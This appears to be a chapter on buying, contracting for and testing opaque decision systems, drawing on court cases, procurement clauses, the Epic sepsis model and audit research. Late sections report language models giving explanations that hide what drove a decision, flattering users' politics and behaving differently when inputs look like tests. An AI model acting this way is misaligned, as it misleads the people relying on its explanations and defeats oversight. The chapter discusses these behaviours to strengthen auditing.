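After choosing which steps to hand over, a deployer needs evidence of how well the system performs them, and the supplier holds much of it. The best time to secure access is before signing the contract, while the supplier still wants the sale. Public bodies in Wisconsin, Texas and Arkansas relied on scores without securing the means to check them, and lawsuits exposed the gaps.

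### Three cases that ended in court

A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision for fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed that Loomis had also driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. When ruling out probation, the judge mentioned Loomis's high scores from COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending by comparing a person with similar offenders.

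Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, treated the weights behind the scores as a trade secret. Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers about past offences in the COMPAS report, but not how the software turned them into a score. The two sides even disagreed about how COMPAS used gender. Loomis argued that gender was a risk factor in itself, while the state argued that COMPAS only compared each offender with others of the same gender.

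In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that judges may consider COMPAS scores, but not to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. A score also may not be the determining factor in whether someone can be supervised safely in the community. Judges must give independent reasons for the sentence, and any report containing the scores must warn them that the weights are secret and that nobody has yet validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

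A judge cannot work out from these warnings how far to discount a score. Loomis lost partly because the sentencing judge said afterwards that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, which is hard for anyone else to verify. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been "a significant problem". The court had refused Northpointe's request to file a brief about the tool. The missing validation study was a separate failure, because Wisconsin could have compared past scores with later offences without knowing the weights.

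Houston's school district rated its teachers using EVAAS scores, which the software company SAS calculated with secret software. The scores estimated how much each teacher had contributed to students' test results. SAS divided each score by its margin of error and sorted the results into five ratings, so a teacher at −2.01 received a worse rating than one at −1.99, even though the difference meant nothing. From 2012, the district could decline to renew a teacher's contract because of a low score.

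SAS withheld its code from the district as well as from the teachers. The district admitted that it neither checked the scores nor paid anyone else to. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores, even with far more access to the code than a teacher would get. To correct one teacher's score, the district would have had to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might have changed every other teacher's score.

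In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court refused to dismiss the teachers' claim that this procedure was unfair. It relied on a 1982 case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests and could not have their samples retested because the samples no longer existed. The court dismissed the teachers' other claims, including that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational measure, because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools".

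The judge did not order SAS to reveal anything, writing that if a secret algorithm is incompatible with a fair procedure, the remedy is to overturn the public body's policy "while leaving the trade secrets intact". The deployer therefore bears the legal consequences of the supplier's secrecy. The district settled that October, as Loewus (2017) reported in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*. According to the union's announcement, republished by Ravitch (2017), the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores that the teachers could not independently test or challenge. The district also had to pay $237,000 in legal costs under the settlement, according to the teachers' union AFT.

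In January 2016, Arkansas' Department of Human Services stopped relying on nurses' judgment to set home-care hours for elderly and disabled people and began using an algorithm. The weak point was the software that implemented it. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016), an account by the lawyers who sued, reports that 47% of participants lost hours. Ethel Jacobs, a bedridden 90-year-old with advanced dementia, went from 46 hours a week to 35.

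During the trial, the algorithm's inventor, Brant Fries, worked through Jacobs's assessment and found that the software had put her in the wrong category. The vendor had installed a version that ignored diabetes-related problems. Fries later estimated that the omission had disadvantaged about 19% of beneficiaries, though he did not consider it an error. The vendor admitted a separate mistake in coding cerebral palsy, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, mostly too few. Jacobs's lawyer, Kevin De Liban, recalls in Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) that for more than a year and a half nobody on the state's staff could explain how the algorithm worked.

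The courts ruled on notice rather than accuracy, so an agency could satisfy these rulings without showing that its software calculated the hours correctly. The federal judge ordered the department to restore Jacobs's hours until it explained the cut in writing. In a separate case, the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order protecting a group of beneficiaries, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. In May 2018 a state judge barred the algorithm until the department had properly adopted a rule for it, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*. The department then passed an emergency rule, which the state's supreme court accepted by five votes to two, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

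### Seven terms to obtain

Source code alone would not have solved all of these problems. Wisconsin needed records of past scores and what happened afterwards, Houston needed a way to recalculate a score, and Arkansas needed to compare the vendor's software with the inventor's specification. The table lists seven contract terms and the objections a deployer should expect.

| Term | Question it helps an overseer answer | What suppliers object to |
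|---|---|---|
| Documentation | What does the system predict, from what data, and for whom does it work badly? | Competitors could copy the design |
| Case-level logs | What went into this case, what came out, and which version ran? | Storage costs and the security of personal data |
| Test access | Would the output change if one fact changed? | Testers could copy the system or learn to cheat it |
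| Notice of changes | Is this still the system that we tested? | Waiting delays repairs, and old versions cost money to run |
| Audit rights that reach subcontractors | Did every firm involved do what it promised? | Disruption, other customers' secrets, and partners who never agreed to an audit |
| Use in court | Can we show a judge how this result came about? | Public disclosure could destroy a trade secret |
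| Remedies | Who must put a fault right, by when, and at whose cost? | Open-ended costs, perhaps for faults in the deployer's own data |

Documentation can be useful without revealing the model's weights. The council in the housing example should ask what the supplier counted as fraud, where the past cases came from, and how often the score is wrong for different groups. If the supplier built its service on another company's model, the council also needs to know which model. The answers are the supplier's own account, so the council needs other contract terms that let it check them.

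A case-level log should record the inputs, the output, the time, the software version and any threshold applied. If someone later discovers a fault, the council can use the log to find everyone affected. In Arkansas, for example, a record of the version used for each assessment would help identify the people whose diabetes the software had ignored. To address the objection about personal data, the council can store the logs itself and delete them on a fixed schedule, after the time for appeals has passed.

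Test access means being able to submit chosen cases in bulk and keep the results. A licence may forbid reverse engineering or the publication of test results, so the contract should expressly permit testing by the deployer and its chosen experts. Suppliers reasonably worry that a fraudster who could query the score freely might learn to stay below the threshold. Restricting access to named testers addresses this risk better than banning tests does.

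Earlier tests lose their value if the supplier can change the system without notice. Suppose the council's service flags 5% of its 99,000 honest claims a year, and an update raises this to 7%. Another 1,980 honest tenants a year, or 165 a month, would then come under suspicion. The council could miss the change if its officers see only individual files. A contract can let the supplier make urgent security repairs immediately and report them afterwards, but require other changes to wait until the council has tested them.

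A council's audit rights need to cover the companies its supplier hires as well as the supplier itself. A contract ordinarily binds only those who sign it, so the council has no automatic right to inspect these subcontractors. The supplier has to put matching duties in its contracts with them, which lawyers call "flowing down" a clause. The Arkansas algorithm passed from its inventor's organisation to a software vendor and then to the state. An audit of the inventor's design alone would have missed the coding mistake.

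The right to use information in court has to cover the people affected as well as the deployer's lawyers. A supplier that fears publication can agree to show its code to an independent expert under a confidentiality order, or to rerun disputed cases in front of both sides. If the supplier refuses both, the deployer should not use the score for decisions the deployer may have to defend. Houston's experience suggests that a court may let the supplier keep its code secret but strike down the deployer's decision-making policy.

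The contract should require the supplier to correct its own faults and rerun every affected case without charge, and should let the buyer suspend payment until the supplier has done both. Houston's school district faced a charge for recalculating scores even when the original was wrong, which gave it a reason to leave mistakes alone. Compensation for people harmed by a decision raises separate questions of liability.

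### Model clauses in Europe and the United States

A deployer can start from the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), which cover most of the seven terms. The clauses require the supplier to describe the system's general logic, what it optimises for, its accuracy for particular groups, and any outside models it uses. The supplier must also test the system before delivery against thresholds set in advance, and in the buyer's environment if the buyer asks.

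The clauses also require automatic logs, which the supplier keeps during the contract and hands over at the end. Real-time access to the logs is optional, as is a strong clause on explaining individual decisions. The explanation clause covers source code and data, and lets the buyer pass on whatever an affected person needs to know. A buyer worried about a case like Houston's should keep the explanation clause in the contract.

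The buyer may audit the supplier once a year or after a "substantial modification". It can interview staff, visit premises, bring in an independent auditor and publish the conclusions. The buyer pays for the auditor and normally covers the supplier's reasonable costs, but owes the supplier nothing if the audit finds a breach. The supplier then has a reasonable period to fix the fault before it is in default.

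The clauses leave gaps that a buyer should fill. The audit clause names only the supplier, so it may not cover subcontractors. The definition of "substantial modification" excludes changes that the supplier planned in its original assessment and changes that affect neither compliance nor the intended purpose. Even for a substantial modification, the clauses require updated documents and a new assessment but set no advance notice period. They also let the supplier judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, although other people bear that risk and might lose their homes.

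The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* includes a lighter version for systems that are not high-risk and a commentary. The Commission describes the clauses as a working document, not its official position. Albert Sanchez-Graells, a procurement scholar, finds the 2025 update minor and the commentary of little help in fitting the clauses into a full contract (Sanchez-Graells, *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*). Buyers still have to do some of the hardest work, such as specifying the required accuracy in an annex left blank.

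In the United States, the White House budget office's memo M-25-22 (2025) sets out what federal agencies' contracts for AI should achieve and leaves much of the drafting to the agencies. Agencies must guard against dependence on a single vendor and monitor performance during the contract. Vendors may not train commercial AI on non-public agency data without the agency's explicit consent, and contracts should require them to give notice before adding new AI features. For high-impact systems, the contract must also allow the agency to carry out the precautions in M-25-21, the companion memo on the use of AI.

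The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the federal government, has spent 2026 writing a contract clause. Its March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), borrowed the definition of "American AI systems" from M-25-22. It would have overridden suppliers' commercial terms, as Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) explains.

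GSA's June revision applied to contracts in which a large language model processes government data. In *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) report that contractors had to pass the revision's duties down to developers, operators, integrators and service providers, including firms that had not signed the main contract. These duties reach further than the European audit clause.

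Suppliers won concessions in the same draft. It exempted trade secrets from the documentation duties, capped the cost of decommissioning, and gave suppliers written notice and a chance to fix a fault before GSA ended a contract for cause (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). GSA also dropped a licence to use the AI "for any lawful Government purpose", a phrase central to wider disputes over use limits. The trade-secret exemption matters most for oversight, because a supplier could use it to withhold a system's weights, which were also missing in the Loomis and Houston cases.

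Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others still objected, partly because the clause might exclude open-source AI (Will, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, 2026). GSA then issued the clause as a "deviation", which lets it change its purchasing terms before formal rulemaking (Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026). The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 with some of the changes industry had requested (Robles, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, 2026). Some commenters on the drafts were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice (Will, *'Hallelujah'*, 2026).

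The final clause is stronger than the European one on updates because it gives the buyer notice of a model change, access to the new model and the right to test it. Knowing when the old model will be withdrawn is of little use to a buyer that cannot try its replacement first. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends that private buyers copy this structure, but warns that they lack GSA's bargaining power.

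A council could combine the European terms on documents, explanation and audit with the American approach to updates and subcontractors. A clause written for modern AI may not cover every opaque system. GSA's June draft, for example, would not have applied to COMPAS, EVAAS or the Arkansas algorithm, because they were not large language models. The European clauses let a buyer include an algorithmic system even if it falls outside the AI Act's definition of AI.

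Small deployers may not be able to get these terms alone. Several councils could buy together, or a council could choose a supplier that offers better access over one whose product is slightly more accurate. If no supplier will agree, the council can still use the service for steps where errors would be small and visible. It should not accept weak terms for decisions to refuse emergency support just because every supplier offers the same terms.

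### Hosted, downloadable and in-house systems

How much a deployer has to ask of the supplier depends on how it obtains the system. With a hosted closed model, the supplier runs the software on its own computers and the deployer sends it cases. With downloadable weights, the deployer gets a copy of the numbers learned in training and can run the model independently. An in-house system is one the deployer builds itself.

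| | Hosted closed model | Downloadable weights | In-house system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the version? | The supplier, within the contract | The deployer | The deployer |
| Who controls the full logs? | Usually the supplier | The deployer | The deployer |
| What can the deployer test? | Whatever the contract and interface allow | The model, including its internal calculations | The model and the data behind it |
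| Can the deployer explain an output? | Rarely, for a large model | Rarely, for a large model | Only if it built something readable |
| What is the main burden? | Dependence on the supplier | Computers, security and skilled staff | All of these, plus design and validation |

A hosted model is often the most practical choice for a small organisation, and the supplier can repair security faults quickly. The council can reduce its dependence on the supplier by passing every request through its own computer and saving what it sends and receives. It then has a basic log even if the supplier doesn't keep a useful one. However, the council still cannot record which version ran unless the supplier identifies it, and it cannot rerun an old case after the supplier withdraws that version.

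Downloadable weights solve both problems. The council can freeze the model, save its settings and rerun a disputed case two years later. It can also test as many cases as it can afford without asking permission or letting the supplier see them. A rule that excluded such models could take away a useful form of control, which is a good reason to take the open-source companies' objections to the GSA clause seriously.

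But a large model's weights do not explain its results, and the council might not know what data the model was trained on. The council could reproduce a score and find out which changes to a file would alter it, but neither would show that the score was a good reason to refuse support. Freezing a model also preserves its faults, so someone has to decide when to replace it.

A public body that builds a system in-house avoids an outside supplier's claim to secrecy, but it can make the same claim itself. Idaho built its own formula for allocating money for disabled people's care and refused to disclose it, calling it a trade secret. Eppink (2023), a lawyer for the families affected, testified to a US Senate committee that the state had used corrupt data and inputs it never validated. Even the formula's creators could not explain its results. A federal court found the system unconstitutional,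 but the families were still in litigation more than seven years later.

In-house work is most attractive when a simple model is good enough. A short set of published rules for selecting claims might catch slightly less fraud than a large model, but an officer could explain each selection and a claimant could point out a mistake. The council should compare the options on its own cases before paying for a more complex system. If that system finds only a few more fraudulent claims, losing the explanations may do more harm than missing those claims.

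### Targets that turn advice into orders

Even a contract that grants excellent access will not protect a reviewer whose employer punishes disagreement with the system. Houston's school district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers whom EVAAS rated ineffective, and it judged principals partly on progress towards that goal. The district argued in court that hearing officers were free to disregard a score. The judge replied that it "beggars belief" they could do so freely when official policy used the same score to identify ineffective teachers.

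A more recent example comes from American health insurance, where many insurers require prior authorisation, meaning a doctor or hospital must get approval before providing certain care. In 2022, a government inspector found that Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to public Medicare for older and disabled people, had wrongly denied some requests. According to MACPAC's *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026), this may have delayed or prevented necessary care.

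UnitedHealth, the largest provider of these plans, owns a company formerly called naviHealth, which manages care after a hospital stay. Its nH Predict tool compares a patient with records of earlier patients to estimate how long they will need care, such as in a nursing home. UnitedHealth says the tool guides care planning and does not make coverage decisions.

The news outlet STAT reported in 2023 that naviHealth had set staff a target in 2022 of keeping patients' stays within 3% of the tool's predicted length, then narrowed it to 1% in 2023. Such a target measures how closely staff follow the estimate, whatever the patients turn out to need. On a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. Even if managers applied the target to an average, staff who gave one patient an extra week would have to shorten other patients' stays by a week in total.

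In October 2024 the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Refusal of Recovery*, a report on how the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers handled requests for care after hospital stays. It found that UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance arm, denied 10.9% of these requests in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. The company was automating more of its process over this period, but the figures do not isolate the effect of nH Predict. The subcommittee also found that a company working group had discussed using machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal and which appeals would succeed.

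Families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. Their complaint alleges that more than 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. The first figure covers only appealed denials, so it doesn't support the 90% error rate for nH Predict that many accounts report. Out of 100,000 denials, these figures would mean about 200 appeals and 180 reversals. They provide almost no evidence about whether the other 99,800 denials were wrong, because those patients may have had weaker claims or been too ill to appeal.

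Figures for the whole Medicare Advantage market are less extreme. The health research organisation KFF found that patients and providers appealed about 10% of prior authorisation denials in 2022 and won at least partly in 83% of those appeals. Many denials were therefore at least partly overturned but, as with the council's refusals, appeals alone cannot show how common mistaken denials are.

In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several of the families' claims but let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth had promised in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so the court could examine whether the company had kept that promise. The judge allowed the families to seek evidence of how the company used the tool, but did not decide whether their allegations were true.

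A deployer can learn from this before the verdict. It should ask the supplier which targets apply to the supplier's staff, and prohibit any that reward agreement with the system. It can instead measure how well reviewers' decisions hold up when an independent expert examines a random sample. The deployer's own managers should follow the same rule, because rewarding agreement in performance reviews can undermine even a good contract.

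### Paying a supplier from the savings

The original, publicly run Medicare programme is testing a payment method that gives suppliers a financial stake in denying requests. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR, began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and is due to run until the end of 2031. Technology companies use AI and other software to help review requests for selected services, including skin substitutes, nerve stimulators and certain knee operations. Medicare pays them a share of the spending their reviews prevent.

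The government has a serious case for trying this. Medicare traditionally pays providers for each service, so they can earn more by providing unneeded care. Officials cite an estimate that Medicare spent up to $5.8 billion in 2022 on services of little or no clinical benefit. They also point to spending on skin substitutes, which rose from about $256 million in 2019 to more than $10 billion in 2024. Unnecessary procedures can also harm patients.

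Under WISeR, software may support an approval, but only a licensed clinician can decide that a request does not meet Medicare's rules. WISeR leaves Medicare's coverage rules unchanged and excludes emergency care. Providers can resubmit a request or appeal a denied claim. Medicare can audit the companies, and it adjusts their payments for the quality of their work, including how quickly and clearly they respond.

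The weak point is that the clinicians work for companies that earn more when spending falls. A clinician's signature does not remove that pressure, just as the Amsterdam court did not find the signatures of Uber's risk team persuasive. Lower spending alone will not show that WISeR has succeeded, because wrongful denials save money too. An evaluation would have to examine a random sample of denials and follow patients who gave up after the first refusal.

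Suppose the supplier of the council's fraud score receives 15% of the value of every refused claim, and the average claim is worth £2,000, so it earns an average of £300 per refusal. If the council refused all 5,850 flagged claims, the supplier would earn £1,755,000, including £1,485,000 from refusing the 4,950 honest tenants. Even if a tenth of those tenants appealed and won, and the supplier had to return those fees, it would keep £1,336,500 from wrongful refusals.

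A penalty for each successful appeal could help, but it would have to be large. Let s be the supplier's fee for a refusal and r the share of wrongful refusals that end in a successful appeal. Wrongful refusals stop being profitable only if the penalty P, on top of returning the fee, satisfies

P ≥ s(1 − r) / r

When r is 10%, the penalty must be at least nine times the fee, or £2,700. If only 0.2% of wrongly refused tenants appealed and all of them won, the penalty would have to be 499 times the fee, or £149,700. A supplier would be unlikely to accept such a term, and one that did would have a strong reason to make appeals difficult.

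The council can avoid this by having an independent reviewer check a random sample of refusals and basing pay on the results. If the sample accurately showed that 900 of the 5,850 refusals were correct, and the council paid £300 for each of those alone, the supplier would earn £270,000 instead of £1,755,000. The supplier would still have no financial reason to leave honest tenants alone, because a wrongful refusal would cost it nothing. It would be simpler to pay a fixed fee for a service that stays within agreed limits on both missed fraud and wrongful suspicion, and the supplier would then earn nothing extra by refusing another claim.

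## Testing a system that cannot be inspected

A deployer whose contract gives it the right to run tests still has to design them. If it sees only outputs, it can use black-box testing, judging the system by its responses to chosen inputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on evidence in AI auditing, treats black-box access as the minimum an informative audit needs. Black-box tests work on any kind of system and show how the one in use behaves. The council in the housing example could test its fraud score this way without knowing whether a short list of rules or a neural network produces it.

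### Preparing a fair trial

The council first has to define a wrong output without referring to the score. If it counts a claim as fraudulent whenever an officer refused it, and officers refuse most flagged claims, the service will look accurate whichever claims it flags. It might do better to count a claim as fraudulent when an investigator who has not seen the score finds a deliberate false statement that changed the amount paid. The council should write the definition down before it sees any results, or it may be tempted to reclassify awkward cases.

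The test cases should come from the council's own claims, because the share of flags that are right depends on how common fraud is among the claims tested. The service in the earlier example detects 90% of fraud and raises false alarms on 5% of honest claims. With 1% of claims fraudulent, only 90 of every 585 flags, or 15%, were right. If the supplier demonstrates the same service on 10,000 claims, half of them fraudulent, it will flag 4,500 fraudulent claims and 250 honest ones, and 95% of the flags will be right. Both figures are accurate, but the council's officers will be working with flags that are right about 15% of the time.

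Test cases drawn from past investigations mostly concern people whom somebody already suspected. A random sample avoids this problem but has to be large. Among 300 random claims the council can expect about three fraudulent ones, far too few to tell whether the service catches 90% of fraud or 50%. It would have to investigate about 10,000 random claims to find 100 frauds. Adding old cases of proven fraud is cheaper, but these include only the frauds that somebody discovered, and the service may do worse on the others.

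The council can then run a silent trial, in which the service scores live claims but the officers deciding them do not see the scores. Live claims include the blank fields and late documents that a tidy test file leaves out. The scores are hidden because an officer who sees a score of 87 will look harder and find more irregularities, so the score will seem to have predicted a result that it helped to cause. The trial also lets the council count the frauds that the service finds and the officers miss, which is the benefit it would be paying for.

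An overall error rate can hide much worse results for one group. A false-alarm rate of 5% could consist of 14% in one district, with a tenth of the honest claimants, and 4% everywhere else. The council should compare false alarms and missed frauds separately for each group, and sample enough cases from the small groups. If it tested 20 honest claimants from that district and 20 from elsewhere, it would expect about three false alarms in the district and one elsewhere, a gap that could easily be chance. With 200 from each, it would expect about 28 and eight, a gap that chance is unlikely to explain.

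Even a clear gap does not show what caused it, since people in one district may have more irregular incomes. To find out, the council can submit the same claim twice with one feature changed. Suppose it submits 1,000 claims, first with an address in district A and then with one in district B, and the service treats 940 of them the same way both times. It flags 45 of the other 60 only with the district A address and 15 only with the district B address. If the address had no consistent effect, the 60 should split about evenly, and chance would produce a split this uneven less than once in a thousand trials (McNemar's test).

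*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automated the method for seven language models making decisions on hiring, loans and university admissions. It used another model to propose features that might matter and to write paired versions of each application. In the hiring task, the models sometimes favoured women or Black applicants, by roughly three to five percentage points, without mentioning the effect of gender or race. The study found no unmentioned effects in the opposite direction, so a test only for prejudice against women or Black applicants would have missed the bias.

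Testing many features produces false discoveries, because at the usual 5% threshold about one in twenty features that have no effect will look influential by chance. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore required stronger evidence the more features they tested. The edits also need checking. Changing an applicant's first name to alter the gender may also suggest a different age or ethnicity, and the test cannot separate the effects of these changes.

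### What a clean sample leaves open

Suppose the council checks 300 random decisions and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 1%

When a test finds no errors, dividing three by the number of cases tested gives an approximate 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate. After 300 cases without an error, that limit is 1%. For a council with 100,000 claims a year, an error rate of 1% would mean 1,000 wrong decisions a year.

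Rare failures are even harder to find. A fault that affects one claim in 10,000 would harm ten claimants a year, but a random sample of 300 would miss it 97% of the time. To rule out a rate that high, the council would need to check about 30,000 random cases and find no errors. Ten cases a year is serious if the fault stops all support to a disabled tenant, but a sample that counts every error equally would not show how serious they are.

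Severe failures also tend to come from unusual circumstances, but a random sample consists mostly of ordinary cases. Suppose 500 of the council's claimants have protected addresses, which the service might misread as missing information. A random sample of 300 claims would include one or two from this group on average, and none 22% of the time. Testing 300 claims from the group would give the council the same assurance about it as the first sample gave about claimants in general. But the council can do this only for groups that somebody thinks of, and the people who ran Arkansas's home-care software did not think to check how it handled cerebral palsy.

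### The Epic Sepsis Model

Hospitals have more experience than councils comparing a supplier's figures with their own. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software, released a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that can cause organ failure, and early treatment saves lives. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model.

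*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%. Epic's documents had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83, but in Michigan it was 0.63. This measure is the chance that a random patient who develops sepsis scores higher than a random patient who does not, so random scores would give 0.5.

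At the hospitals' alert threshold, the model flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flags were right. Wong, Otles and colleagues also examined what the model added to ordinary care, and found that it flagged only 183 sepsis patients whose clinicians had not given them antibiotics in time.

Much of the gap came from different definitions of a correct prediction. According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can score well under that definition by recognising patients whom doctors are already treating. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of public health agencies and excluded scores generated after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers,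 said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition that meant little to hospitals or patients.

Epic replied that the researchers had skipped the tuning that should come before deployment and had used a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients. The threshold could explain some of the false alarms, but not the low area under the curve, which is calculated across all thresholds. Epic also denied that the model was secret. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* quotes a company representative as saying that customers' administrators could see the full formula and its inputs. If so, hospitals had access to the formula but had not learned from it how well the model worked. The Michigan team found out by comparing the model's scores with patients' records.

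University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the Epic sepsis model's performance also varied across the nine hospitals in a follow-up study of more than 800,000 patient encounters. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, tested the model in two county emergency departments, where it caught 14.7% of sepsis cases and gave a median warning of zero minutes.

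Epic released a second version in 2022, using an international clinical definition of sepsis. Doctors from leading healthcare organisations had helped Epic choose the definition, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. Hospitals can also retrain this version on their own patients' data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) examined 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had retrained it. The area under the curve ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, roughly in line with Epic's own 0.83 to 0.86, and the new version outperformed the old one at all four systems.

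The new version still produces many false alarms. When the researchers set it to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of its flags were right. This required a threshold score of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital cannot safely copy another's threshold. The researchers also had to exclude patients who developed sepsis within an hour and before a blood count was available, because the model gives no reliable score that early. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases in Michigan, and if they are counted as missed, the model caught about 42% of all cases there.

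The old version ran silently during this study, but the new one sent live alerts. These alerts could have prompted doctors to order the cultures and antibiotics that count towards the definition of sepsis, which would make the new version look more accurate than it was. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch, so this effect was probably small. They also report that more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study.

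### Seeing more than outputs

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that testers who see only outputs will miss serious faults. An AI system can receive more possible inputs than anyone could try, so testers must guess which ones matter. A finite set of queries can reveal failures but cannot rule out others. The 1% limit from 300 clean cases holds only if future claims resemble the sample. Testers also cannot tell whether a good answer came from the model itself or from a filter that blocked a bad one. A supplier that knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault.

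They distinguish "white-box" access to a system's internal workings from "outside-the-box" access to records of how the supplier developed and deployed it.

| Access | What a tester can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | That a failure exists, and how common it is in a given population | What causes it, and whether untried inputs would do worse |
| Internals, including the weights | Which inputs make the system fail, what information it represents, and which harmful abilities further training could bring back | Whether a large model is free of faults, since methods for interpreting one are incomplete |
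| Training and development records | What the supplier counted as correct, whose data it used, and which faults it already knew about | How the finished system behaves on the deployer's cases |

Access to internals makes the search for failures more efficient because a tester can calculate how small changes to the input would affect the output, and pursue the most damaging ones. It can sometimes also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may flatter users by adapting its answers to their politics. A tester who sees only the outputs can collect conversations and look for flattery. A tester with full access would have stronger evidence that the chatbot does not adapt if they found that nothing in its internal calculations distinguished conservative users from liberal ones.

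The case for examining internals is strongest for large general-purpose models, where nobody can list the possible misuses and a dangerous ability may lie dormant. A council buying a fraud score would probably learn more from the training records. A black-box test might show that the score runs high in one district, and the records might explain why, for example because earlier investigators had concentrated there. Epic's customers also needed to know how the company had defined sepsis, which they could not have worked out from the weights. Tests are still necessary, because a supplier can document a sensible process and deliver a system with a coding error.

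Suppliers object that wider access could expose trade secrets, or let someone steal a model and misuse it. These are real risks, and withholding the weights does not remove them entirely, because a tester may be able to reconstruct weights from other internal data. Casper and colleagues describe several ways to reduce them:

- The supplier keeps the model on its own computers and lets testers run their tools on it remotely, without copying the weights. Testers can first develop those tools on a mock version.
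- Testers with unrestricted access work in a secure room on the supplier's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends inspectors to nuclear facilities.
- Testers sign confidentiality agreements and accept rules on conflicts of interest, as financial auditors do.

Remote access is the cheapest of these to repeat, but nobody has yet worked out how to make it both flexible and secure. Suppliers and testers will also disagree about which requests go too far, so someone needs the authority to settle disputes. On the legal side, Casper and colleagues point out that developers already trust employees with the secrets an auditor would see, and regularly try to hire researchers from competitors. An auditor bound by professional rules may be a smaller risk than an employee who leaves. A single council is unlikely to persuade a supplier to allow on-site inspections, and might do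 better to rely on an outside specialist who tests for many customers.

### Extra problems with language models

If the council replaces its scoring service with a language model that reads whole files, one run per file is no longer enough. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same file can produce different answers. Suppose the model wrongly flags a particular file 30% of the time. A single run would miss the error 70% of the time, while ten runs would all miss it only about 3% of the time. The council should record how often the answer changes, since a claimant's rent should not depend on which run an officer happened to see. However, thirty files run ten times each are still a sample of only thirty claimants, so even if the test found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 10%.

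A language model can also explain each decision fluently, but the explanation may omit the factor that determined it. Arcuschin and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 two versions of a loan application with identical finances and different religious affiliations. The model rejected one, citing the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, saying the same ratio was acceptable given the applicant's creditworthiness. Neither explanation mentioned religion. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where changing the applicant's religion changed the decision.

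An officer who read only one of the explanations would have had no reason to object to it. The loan applications were synthetic, the seven models are no longer the newest, and about a third of the effects the study detected had 95% confidence intervals that included zero. A deployer should therefore repeat the experiment on its own model before drawing conclusions about any particular feature. But it should not accept a written explanation as evidence of why the model made a decision unless changing the stated reason also changes the result.

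Testers should use realistic files, because a model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. More generally, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems were weakening in the institute's pre-release tests.

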